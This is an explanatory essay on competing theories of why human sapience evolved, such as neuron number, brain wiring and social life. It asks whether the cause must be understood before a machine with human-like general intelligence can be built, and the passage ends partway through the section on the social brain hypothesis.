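# The unknown origin of human sapience and whether it must be understood before a machine can have it

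## What sapience is and why its unknown cause is thought to matter

Sapience is the set of abilities that distinguishes human thought from that of other animals: language, abstract and causal reasoning, planning, and invention that builds on earlier invention. Biologists agree that it evolved and that the human brain grew much larger in the process, but they disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to the number of cells in the human brain, and others to the demands of life in close-knit groups, to the physical problems of climbing, foraging and toolmaking, or to culture and language, which let each generation start from what the last one knew.

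The question of what made humans sapient has puzzled biologists since Darwin, and it now matters in practice because engineers are trying to build machines with the same abilities. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi connect the question both to how natural intelligence evolved and to the mechanisms that an artificial one would probably need. Some people go further and argue that nobody can set out to make a machine with human-like intelligence and expect to succeed without knowing what made humans sapient. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "sapience" and "cause" mean.

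### Sapience, sentience and intelligence

In 1958, the philosopher Herbert Feigl used "sapience" for human-level intelligence and reflective thought, and distinguished it from "sentience", the capacity to feel. Birch (2024), in *The Concept of Sentience*, keeps the distinction and narrows sentience to the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. That definition doesn't require reflective thought, so an animal could suffer without being sapient. Feigl also considered the possibility of intelligence without feeling. Electronic devices of the 1950s already carried out proofs and played games, but he thought that feeling plausibly required complex organic processes, a view that Birch and many others have come to doubt. The dispute about the cause of sapience concerns reasoning and planning, and a machine's ability to do these is a separate matter from its capacity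 to feel.

Writers define sapience differently. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky include self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. Brandom (2018) ties the word more tightly to reasoning in language, where a sentence can serve as a premise or a conclusion. This stricter definition suits a theory of meaning but works less well for comparing species, because it comes close to making language the key to sapience before anyone has looked at the evidence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's looser definition leaves the role of language open.

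Sapience is also narrower than intelligence. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for an ability to reason, solve problems and learn across many kinds of task. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounts for more than 40% of the variation in their scores. But Laland and Seed (2021) point out in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that mice and rats show a similar pattern across batteries of tests. A rat can have general intelligence in this sense without anything like sapience.

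Human-like general intelligence, which some engineers hope to build, is the ability to learn and do about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this breadth by noting that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn the other's skill, whereas a human can learn both by watching. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* instead defines "human-like" by outcome, as whatever intelligence and character a species needs to develop an advanced technological society. The task-based standard is easier to apply to a single machine, and it leaves open how closely, if at all, the machine's inner workings resemble a brain.

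### What has to be explained

Particular experiments show the gap between people and other apes most clearly, and Laland and Seed describe several. Researchers have taught chimpanzees to communicate with signs, and one, Washoe, learned the meaning of more than 300. Yet the longest recorded utterance of another, Nim Chimpsky, was sixteen signs long, used only five different signs, and mostly asked for an orange. Two-year-old children already produce varied sentences with the words in the right grammatical relations.

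Causal reasoning shows a similar contrast. In the "trap task", an animal has to get food out of a tube or box that has a hole in the middle with a trap beneath it. Food pushed the wrong way falls into the trap. Apes, capuchin monkeys and members of the crow family can all solve this, but an animal can pass by learning which direction works, without understanding what the trap does. Researchers therefore move the trap, so that it either still blocks the food or now supports it like a bridge. Most chimpanzees and crows fail to adjust, while preschool children usually succeed.

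Planning separates humans from other animals less clearly. Scrub-jays store extra food in a room where they have learned to expect no breakfast, and apes will pass up a small reward now to keep a tool that earns a better one later. But when a reward could fall from either of two exits, children aged three or four held a hand under each, while apes in the same experiment did not. Laland and Seed caution that this result has other possible interpretations. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a puzzle-box experiment on learning from others, in which some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one- or two-stage solutions by watching, but only children, aged three to four, learned three-stage solutions. Human technology depends on this kind of learning because people must pass on each improvement for it to outlast its inventor.

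In most of these cases, other animals can do part of the task. Laland and Seed conclude that no trait unique to humans explains human performance by itself, and that people stand out as all-rounders whose abilities strengthen one another. If they are right, there may be no single missing ingredient to find. An explanation would have to account for a whole set of abilities, many of which differ from those of apes in degree.

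The growth of the human brain also needs explaining. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, estimate that it tripled in size over about four million years, starting from the australopiths, early relatives of humans with brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Bodies grew too, but not enough to account for the change. An australopith's brain was about twice as large as its body size would predict, and a modern human's is more than five times as large.

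Neurons are cells that receive and send signals, and they pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. Most of it is neocortex, the part that researchers most often link to reasoning. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds most of a human's neurons and helps to control and predict sequences of movement. A human brain has about three times the volume and three times the neurons of a chimpanzee's, and neocortex makes up a larger share of it.

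Fossil skulls show how large a brain was but almost nothing about what its owner could think. Researchers studying human origins therefore often ask why the brain grew, and treat the answer as part of the explanation for sapience. Brain growth is a reasonable but imprecise stand-in for the appearance of sapience. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* points to *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago. It made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, less than a third the size of a modern human's. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes long periods of little change within the overall expansion of the brain, and treats these as evidence against any explanation that relies on steady pressure from social life within a species.

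### Three senses of "cause"

The question of what caused human sapience can mean several things. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any trait, which Nesse (2018) sets out in *Tinbergen's four questions*: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what its evolutionary history was, and how it affected survival and reproduction. A full explanation of fever, for example, includes both how the body detects an infection and raises its temperature, and how fever helped the sick to survive.

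The evolutionary history of sapience is mostly a record of what changed and when, such as the growth in brain size. The other questions are each about a cause, and people who argue about sapience don't keep them separate.

A **selection pressure** is a feature of the environment or social life that gave individuals with a trait better survival or more offspring. Candidate pressures include group life, difficult foraging and the benefits of learning from others. Much of the evidence comes from comparative studies, which compare traits statistically across species while allowing for shared ancestry. For instance, a researcher might test whether primates that live in larger groups also have larger brains. A trait can also spread without any pressure in its favour. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which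 large brains evolve as a by-product of selection on fertility, though its starting point is that the reason for the expansion "remains uncertain".

A **mechanism** is the set of parts and processes in a brain or machine that produces an ability. The number of neurons in the cortex and the way they connect are facts about mechanism. Cantlon and Piantadosi also make a claim about mechanism when they argue that human brains differ from those of other primates chiefly in how much information they can store and pass between systems.

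**Development** covers what a child must learn while growing up and the conditions that make this learning possible. Cantlon and Piantadosi observe that language, mathematics, logical reasoning and technology generally have to be learned. The youngest children lack them. The human brain seems unusually well suited to a long education. Laland and Seed report that the activity of genes involved in synapses peaks in the front part of the human cortex about five years after birth, compared with several months in chimpanzees. Upbringing alone is not enough, though. Apes raised by people do better on tests than other apes but still fall far short of humans.

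These senses matter because two claims about "the cause" can seem to conflict when they answer different questions. Suppose that a few members of an ancestral species inherited a genetic variant that gave them more neurons in the cortex, which let them keep track of more friends and enemies. In a solitary species, the variant would have used energy and brought little benefit. In a species that lived in large, quarrelsome groups, its carriers might have kept more allies, eaten better and raised more young, and the average number of neurons would have risen over many generations. Both explanations would then be correct, since neuron number would explain how the descendants managed their social lives and group life would explain why natural selection had favoured the extra neurons.

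The story is only an illustration, and the real sequence may have run the other way. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that brains could have grown for some unrelated reason and then made larger groups possible. Neuron number would still be part of the mechanism, so a biologist who is wrong about why sapience evolved can still be right about how it works.

Even biologists have trouble distinguishing the senses. They often call the evolutionary explanation of a trait its "ultimate" cause, but *More on how and why*, a reply to critics of an earlier paper, shows that several of those critics use the term incompatibly, some for a trait's function and others for its history.

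### The argument from the unknown cause

The argument that links this biological dispute to machines has a simple form:

1. Nobody has established what caused human sapience.
2. Builders must know what causes sapience before they can recreate it.
3. Therefore, until someone finds the cause, it is implausible that anyone will deliberately build a machine with human-like general intelligence.

The understanding requirement is the premise that builders must understand what causes sapience before they can give it to a machine. Some people who think about minds and machines defend it. How plausible it seems depends on what "cause" means and on what builders actually do.

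Most AI builders today work with neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength. These strengths are the network's parameters, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles liken to synapses. The builders choose the overall design, the data and the measure of error, but they don't set the parameters by hand. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and, after each batch, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text, and then usually on tasks such as answering questions or writing software.

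The claim that the cause of sapience is unknown is strongest if "cause" means selection pressure, because the human brain expanded only once and nobody can rerun the event. But the claim that we must understand the cause before a machine can be sapient is then weak. An engineer who learned that sapience was an advantage in large groups, or in the search for buried roots, would still not know which parts to assemble. The knowledge might help someone who planned to evolve minds inside a simulated world and needed to decide what to reward, but few builders work that way.

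If "cause" means mechanism, the claim that we must understand sapience before building it is much more appealing. A person who designs a device part by part needs some idea of what the parts must do. The claim that the cause is unknown also holds up, though less completely. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that researchers looking for a general explanation have not agreed on a cognitive mechanism or a biological basis, and Laland and Seed warn that a difference in performance between species rarely reveals the mechanism behind it. But neuroscientists know a fair amount about neurons, synapses and the layout of the cortex, so a defender of the argument has to say how much knowledge is enough.

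The developmental reading suits builders who rely on training. They would need to know what a learner must acquire and what experience would supply it, but might need to know less about the finished mechanism, since training produces it. This knowledge is also incomplete. Psychologists know roughly when children acquire many abilities but are less sure which features of a child's experience are essential.

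The argument that machines cannot yet be sapient, because the cause of human sapience is unknown and must be understood first, is valid only if "cause" means the same thing in both premises. The long debate over why large brains evolved is about selection pressures, so it does not show that we are ignorant of the mechanism, which is what an engineer would need to understand. The version worth testing uses "cause" to mean mechanism in both premises. For machines that learn, a variant would use it to mean how sapience develops.

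Even that version of the argument moves from premises about sapience as it arose in humans to a conclusion about any machine that can do the full range of human tasks. If a quite different arrangement of parts could do those tasks, a builder might find it without learning how the human brain does them. A defender could limit the conclusion to machines that think as humans do. The argument would then be easier to defend, but it would no longer rule out a machine that matched people at every cognitive task by other means.

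## Neuron number

Neurons do the brain's processing, so having more of them might make new kinds of thinking possible. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, has made the best-known case that neuron number sets people apart. She argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that has grown very large. Primates fit unusually many neurons into a given mass of brain, and people, with the largest primate brain, have more neurons in the cerebral cortex than any other animal, about 16 billion. Her claim concerns the mechanism behind human sapience, not the selection pressure that favored it.

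### Counting the neurons in a brain

Nobody can count billions of cells, so every figure is an estimate from samples. In the older method, stereology, a researcher counts the cells inside small frames placed at sampled points on thin slices of preserved brain, then scales the count up to the whole volume. Cell density varies from place to place, so the result depends on how well a few frames represent the whole tissue.

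In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator, a method that avoids this problem by turning the brain into a uniform liquid. A researcher cuts the brain into regions and grinds each piece in detergent, which dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Because each cell has one nucleus, the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researcher adds a dye that makes DNA glow, records the liquid's volume, shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and counts the nuclei in a few small samples under a microscope. If the samples average a million nuclei per millilitre and there are 200 millilitres of liquid, the tissue contained 200 million cells.

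An antibody then marks the neurons by binding to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells. If a quarter of the nuclei contain NeuN, the tissue contained 50 million neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, but Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues consider them too rare to affect the totals (*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, 2017).

In 2009 Herculano-Houzel's group used the method on the brains of four men and reported an average of 86 billion neurons. This replaced the round figure of 100 billion, which had circulated for years without a clear source. About 16 billion of the neurons were in the cortex, and most of the rest were in the cerebellum.

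In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) argues that four brains are too few to support a figure as exact as 86 billion. The four counts averaged 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, which gives a standard error of about 4 billion. With only four counts, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.182 standard errors on either side of the average, so the data are compatible with a true average anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion.

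A second group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion. The same calculation gives an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the first. The men's brains were heavier, and Goriely calculates that scaling the women's average by weight would raise it to 78.6 billion. But weight seems a poor guide, because the two lightest of the women's brains had the most neurons. Age or small differences in laboratory procedure might also have contributed, but nobody knows by how much.

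This uncertainty matters little for the comparison with apes. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for the whole chimpanzee brain and 33 billion for the gorilla's, so even a human count of 61 billion would be more than twice the chimpanzee's and nearly twice the gorilla's.

The cortex figure, on which the theory depends, is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individual estimates from 7.2 to 32 billion. The lowest individual estimate is close to the usual figure for a chimpanzee. If that estimate is accurate and the person could talk and reason normally, then a human can be sapient with roughly as many cortical neurons as an ape. But it may equally be a measurement error.

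### Why primates have so many neurons for their size

Across species, brain mass (*M*) rises with the number of neurons (*N*) as *M* = *aN*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *a* is a constant. If the exponent *b* were 1, a brain with ten times as many neurons would be ten times as heavy, and a higher exponent would make it heavier still. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2025) give exponents of 1.130 for primates and 1.291 for other mammals. With ten times the neurons, a primate brain becomes 10<sup>1.130</sup>, or about 13.5, times as heavy, and another mammal's brain about 19.5 times as heavy. The gap is wider for the cortex alone, where the exponents are 1.087 and 1.576, so ten times the neurons requires about 12 times the mass in a primate and 38 times in another mammal.

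The difference comes from the size of the neurons. In most mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger ones, counting the branching fibres that connect each neuron to others, so the cells are further apart. Across primate species, neurons stay much the same size as their number grows. Primates therefore avoided most of the fall in neuron density that other mammals underwent, though they did not pack their neurons more tightly than their ancestors did. The brain's other cells, many of which support and insulate neurons, have a similar density in every mammal examined, so they do not explain the difference.

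Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues compiled the counts below, which show that brain mass is a poor guide to the number of cortical neurons when species are not closely related. A giraffe and a rhesus monkey have about the same number, although the giraffe's brain is more than seven times as heavy.

| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
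| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, conclude that the human brain follows all the scaling rules for primate brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. They suggest that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains other apes. The fit to the rules is loose, though. The formula that predicts cortical neurons from a primate's total brain mass gives 24.5 billion for a human, about 50% more than the number counted.

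The idea that the number of cortical neurons determines ability rests mainly on correlations. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite studies in which species with more cortical neurons were better at judging quantities and at holding back a habitual response that no longer worked. Among birds, *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that species with more neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, invent new behaviours more often. The same link holds for brain size, both absolute and relative to the body. Because brain size and neuron number tend to rise together, their effects are hard to separate, so the most useful evidence comes from animals whose neuron number is unusually high or low for their brain size.

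### Elephants and whales

Several animals have larger brains than people. If their cortices also held more neurons, the theory would be in serious trouble.

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) estimates that an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure, by doubling the count from half of one male's brain. But 97.5% of these neurons were in the cerebellum. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, despite having twice the mass of a human cortex. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, whereas the elephant has almost 45. The team suspects that the extra neurons help to control the trunk, which has no bones or joints to restrict how it moves.

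This result fits the theory only because the theory changed. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that ability depended on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which meant an elephant should far outdo a person. After the elephant count, the theory included only cortical neurons. There are good reasons to treat the cortex as special, but the narrower theory needed a test on an animal that had not been used to develop it.

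In 2007 Eriksen and Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that the minke whale's cortex has 12.8 billion neurons, not far short of the human figure. In 2014 Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues used the isotropic fractionator on hoofed mammals, whales' closest living relatives, in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. Their scaling rule implied that even a very large whale would have only a few billion cortical neurons.

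In 2025, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues recounted the neurons in the minke whale's cortex. They processed the cortex from the right half of one adult male's brain in 148 separate blocks, then doubled the total to cover both halves. They found 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the stereological estimate. The hoofed-mammal rule had predicted 2.9 billion. Minke whales would have to vary enormously in neuron number for the choice of animal to explain the fourfold difference. A larger concern is that the recount comes from the laboratory whose theory it tested, and no independent group has repeated it.

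The two methods give similar counts of the whale's other brain cells, so the dispute is only about neurons. The researchers who did the recount attribute the earlier, higher figure to undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in frames that held on average less than one neuron each. This explanation seems incomplete, because small random samples should give estimates both above and below the true number, and it is not obvious why all of them would be several times too high.

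The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, raises the same difficulty. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used stereology to estimate an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex of ten of these animals, about twice as many as in humans. The researchers counted only about 198 neurons per animal, but all ten estimates fell between 29 and 46 billion. They concluded that the number of neocortical neurons cannot explain why people are cleverer than whales. The hoofed-mammal rule predicts about 3 billion for the closely related short-finned pilot whale.

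Nobody has yet published a count of a pilot whale's neurons by the isotropic fractionator, so the number is still uncertain. If stereology overestimated it by the same factor as the minke's, the pilot whale has about 9 billion cortical neurons, similar to a gorilla. If the estimate was twice the true number, the pilot whale still has more cortical neurons than a person. The killer whale's number is uncertain too. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times*, measured the density of neurons at four places in the cortex and concluded that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal. But their average gave each layer of the cortex equal weight. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that a whale's outermost layer is thick and has almost no neurons, which would make the average too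 high.

Some versions of the theory would survive a high count. Minke whale neurons have fewer of the small spines that receive signals than giraffe neurons do, and the paper reporting the recount suggests that whale neurons may also use much of their energy to produce heat. Whale neurons might therefore do less than primate ones. But anyone who defends the theory this way accepts that the number of neurons is only part of the explanation.

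### Ravens and apes

Birds can be clever with very small brains. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted tests that other researchers had given to chimpanzees and orangutans. The ravens had to follow food as it moved between cups, choose the larger of two quantities, pick a tool that would work, and use a human's pointing or gaze to find a reward. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, although one dropped out early. They did about as well as the apes with quantities and reading a person's intentions, slightly worse on causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse on spatial tasks.

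Densely packed neurons help explain how a brain of about 15 grams can do this. *Bird brains* describes counts by Olkowicz and colleagues showing that parrots and songbirds, which include ravens, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and more of those neurons are in the forebrain. Cantlon and Piantadosi count the similarity between crows and monkeys as a success for their theory, which also relies on neurons.

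The absolute numbers fit less well. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, and a chimpanzee's cortex has five or six times as many. If the absolute number decides ability, the apes should have scored much higher than the ravens, but there was no clear difference in performance. The tests may be too coarse to show the apes' advantage, and scores depend heavily on how researchers run them. In another study, four parrot species performed at chance on most of the same battery, although parrots have done well in other studies. Bird neurons may also work more efficiently because signals travel shorter distances between them.

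### How more capacity could produce new kinds of thought

More neurons might only make an animal quicker or more accurate at what it already does. Sapience seems to involve abilities that other animals lack altogether, so the theory must explain how adding neurons could produce new abilities.

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that genetic changes raised information capacity throughout the human brain. By information capacity they mean the amount that a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which explain human sapience by a single faculty, such as one for grammar or for reading other minds. They point out that a language faculty would not account for toolmaking.

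The number of items an animal can keep in mind could limit which rules it can learn. Someone who sees the letters AB has no reason to think that they will repeat, and ABA is still not enough to tell, but ABAB reveals the repetition. An animal that can keep only three items in mind will therefore never discover the rule, however clever it is in other respects. It can memorise each short sequence, but it cannot work out how a longer one would continue. Keeping one more item in mind makes the rule learnable. Analogies also require keeping four items in mind, since "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" relates four things.

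From the theory they derive three predictions:

- Other animals should partly succeed at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human faculty.
- Humans should outperform other animals even on basic tests of learning and memory.
- Small increases in capacity should sometimes open up new kinds of ability.

There is plenty of evidence of partial success. In one study, researchers gave a child and a bonobo similar experience with spoken language and a keyboard of symbols. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so it had some grasp of word order. It struggled with requests involving two objects, such as handing over both the peas and the sweet potatoes. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Either a limit on how much the bonobo could hold in mind or a specifically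 human talent for grammar would explain this, because longer sentences also contain more grammar.

Tests that depend little on language are more useful here. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy at picking the odd one out of three wooden objects, and six-year-old children needed 96. Pigeons forgot items about three times as fast as monkeys, which forgot them about three times as fast as people. These are large differences on simple tasks, although instruction and words such as "different" could have helped the children.

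To test the third prediction, Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that searches for the shortest program that generates a sequence. Given "abbabbabb", for instance, it can join two b's, put an a in front and repeat the result three times. If the program is shorter than the sequence, the model has found a pattern it can extend. Otherwise it does best to memorise the data. Cantlon and Piantadosi examined every possible sequence of a given length and found that for short ones there was generally no program shorter than the sequence. The model could discover patterns once it could remember more than four or five items.

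The model shows that a small memory would prevent an animal from learning many rules, but not that apes have a memory that small. After a year of practice on a touchscreen, chimpanzees that had to recall the positions of five briefly shown numerals generally performed within the human range. With six numerals, chimpanzees scored 65% and people 80%. In a similar task, baboons did better than chance only with three or four items, while people managed up to six. Judging by these results, the baboons' limit is near the critical threshold, but chimpanzees appear to have crossed it. Apes might still fail when items arrive slowly or must be combined with other information, which would make the theory harder to test by counting items.

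Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a computer's working memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer, it can recognise only patterns that require a fixed amount of memory. It can check that As and Bs alternate, but not that a run of As is followed by an equally long run of Bs, because the count might grow without limit. Human language seems to need more powerful processing than this. But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and every brain has a finite memory, so strictly applied it puts humans in the same limited class as baboons. It works better as an analogy, like their other example, the improvement in artificial neural networks when builders add parameters.

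Cantlon and Piantadosi usually describe the biological change behind increased capacity as an increase in neuron density. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report about 21,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter in the human cortex and up to 122,000 in the mouse's. The squirrel monkey also has more neurons than a human under each square millimetre of cortex. A version of the theory based on the total number of neurons avoids this objection.

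### Experiments that add neurons

Comparisons between species can't show that extra neurons cause better thinking, since species differ in many other ways. The ideal experiment would add neurons to one animal but not to its twin.

*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* compared guppies that researchers had bred for large or small brains. The large-brained females had more neurons, at about the same density, and earlier experiments had found that they did better on some tests of learning. Selecting for bigger brains can evidently increase both neuron number and performance, though it may also have changed other features of the fish.

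Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells, which divide in the embryo before producing neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* estimates that the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, or roughly 8 billion more. If all the extra neurons form within the normal period of about 112 days, the human embryo must produce almost 3 million of them an hour. The increase probably comes from both more progenitors and a longer period of production. The human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes, with the same proportions of cell types in them, much as one would expect if it were an enlarged ape cortex.

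One gene that increases the number of progenitors is ARHGAP11B, which people have and chimpanzees lack. It arose as a partial copy of an older gene after the two lineages separated. Florio and colleagues (2015) introduced it into mouse embryos and saw more progenitors of a type plentiful in developing human brains. In about half the embryos, the normally smooth cortex began to fold. Heide and colleagues (2020) then put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex. The fetuses developed a larger, more folded neocortex with more neurons in its upper layers. The researchers ended the experiment before birth, so they did not learn how such a monkey would behave.

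Xing and colleagues (2021) raised mice with the human gene ARHGAP11B to adulthood. The animals kept their larger neocortex and extra neurons, and they adapted modestly better when a remembered solution stopped working. They were also less anxious, which could by itself make a mouse more willing to try something else. These experiments show that a single human gene can enlarge the cortex of another mammal, and they give some reason to think the extra neurons are useful. Neanderthals also carried ARHGAP11B, so it cannot explain any difference between them and modern humans.

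### Small brains in the human family

If sapience needs about 16 billion cortical neurons, then members of the human family with much smaller brains should have lacked it. *Homo floresiensis*, the metre-tall toolmaker from Indonesia, is the best-known test. Its brain measured some 430 cubic centimetres, for which the primate formula gives about 8 billion cortical neurons, the same as it predicts for a chimpanzee. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, had a brain of roughly 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. The formula gives it 9 to 11 billion cortical neurons, close to a gorilla's count.

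Neither estimate is secure, because brains don't fossilise and the formula is quite inaccurate for living people. But *Homo floresiensis* would have needed neurons packed twice as densely as the formula predicts to reach the human number. It is more likely that about as many neurons as an ape has were enough to make stone tools with some skill.

Toolmaking is only one part of sapience, and nobody knows whether *Homo floresiensis* could speak. The evidence from *Homo naledi* would be stronger, but it is disputed. In 2023 Berger and colleagues argued that the species deliberately buried its dead deep in a cave and perhaps engraved the walls. Other archaeologists replied that the bodies could have reached their positions naturally and that nothing securely links the engravings to the species. If the burials are real, they suggest planning and shared customs in a creature with far fewer neurons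 than any estimate of the modern human average.

Brain shape is another possible explanation. Holloway and colleagues (2018) studied the impressions that *Homo naledi* brains left inside the skull and found that parts of the frontal lobe resembled those of larger-brained humans more than those of apes. The small brain of *H. naledi* might have been organised in a human way.

### Wiring as a rival explanation

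A brain's function depends on how its neurons are connected as well as on how many it has, and a neuron count does not measure the connections. Rilling and colleagues (2008) used scans to trace the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links areas people use for language. In humans it reaches far into the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, but in chimpanzees and macaques this part is much smaller or missing.

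In birds, too, brains with similar numbers of neurons can evidently be built quite differently. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* notes that parrots and songbirds have similar numbers and densities of neurons in the pallium, but that parrots have a greatly enlarged pathway from the forebrain to the cerebellum, which resembles one in primates.

Another gene that only humans have, SRGAP2C, affects connections more directly. Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that mice carrying it formed more connections between distant parts of the cortex and were better at learning to distinguish objects by touch. This behavioural evidence is about as good as that for ARHGAP11B, so gene experiments in mice don't favour neuron number over wiring.

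The two explanations may not be fully separate. A brain with twice as many neurons cannot connect each one to all the others, because the fibres would take up too much room, so growth forces changes in wiring. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* attributes human abilities to the pattern of connections but traces much of that pattern to the larger number of neurons and cortical areas. The small-brained hominins would be hard to explain on this view if they really had human-like abilities.

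The theory has a more basic limitation for someone trying to build a sapient machine, because it explains how a person differs from a chimpanzee but not what they share. A chimpanzee's cortex already learns, remembers, recognises objects and controls a body. Evolution could enlarge that cortex without redesigning it, but an engineer who knew only that people have two or three times as many neurons would still need a system with those abilities to enlarge.

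## Life in complex social groups

The adult human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so natural selection would have enlarged it only if the benefit outweighed the extra energy use. According to the social brain hypothesis, the benefit came from managing life in bonded groups, in which animals keep up long-term relationships with particular companions. Robin Dunbar, the Oxford psychologist who developed the hypothesis, argues in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998) that the difficulty of finding food cannot fully explain primates' large brains, because even primates that live mainly on leaves have unusually large brains for mammals.

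In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar combined this selection pressure with a mechanism based on neuron number. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can keep track of at once.

### From outwitting rivals to holding a group together

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that primates became intelligent by dealing with one another. Humphrey reasoned that companions are harder to deal with than most physical things because they react. A rival who has lost food to a trick, for example, may be more careful next time. If the cleverer animals have more young, each generation grows up among cleverer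 rivals. Intelligence could then keep rising without any change in the climate or the food supply.

In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected work on this idea in the book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which emphasised deception and shifting alliances. In one of their best-known cases, a young baboon watched an adult dig up a root and then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root. He may have planned this or just learned that screaming brings food. Dunbar considered the evidence for the hypothesis at that stage anecdotal at best.

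Dunbar looked for quantitative evidence instead. As Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018) recount in *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, he and Susanne Shultz later shifted the emphasis to the problem of holding a group together by recognising its members, keeping up friendships and defusing conflict. The Machiavellian and bonding versions are hard to separate in monkeys, which have both rivals and friends. They make different predictions about animals that live in close groups but gain nothing by cheating one another. Such animals should need large brains if relationships are demanding in themselves, but not if large brains evolved to outwit rivals.

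### From predators to cortex

Dunbar's explanation begins with predators, which primates can protect themselves from by being large or by living in large groups. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), he argues that groups became especially valuable to species that moved onto open ground, where there are few trees to escape into.

In *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* (1993), Dunbar reports that harassment and stress increase with group size. Monkeys and apes protect themselves by forming coalitions, small sets of allies that come to one another's aid. They maintain these alliances by grooming, and in larger groups they spend more time grooming their few closest allies. A group that fails to contain its conflicts splits up, and its members lose some of the protection it gave them.

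Each animal must therefore keep track of its own relationships and some between others, because threatening a weak animal that has a strong friend is risky. A group of five contains ten pairs of animals, a group of 50 contains 1,225, and a group of 150 contains 11,175. No animal needs to know about every pair, but the amount of information that might matter grows much faster than the group.

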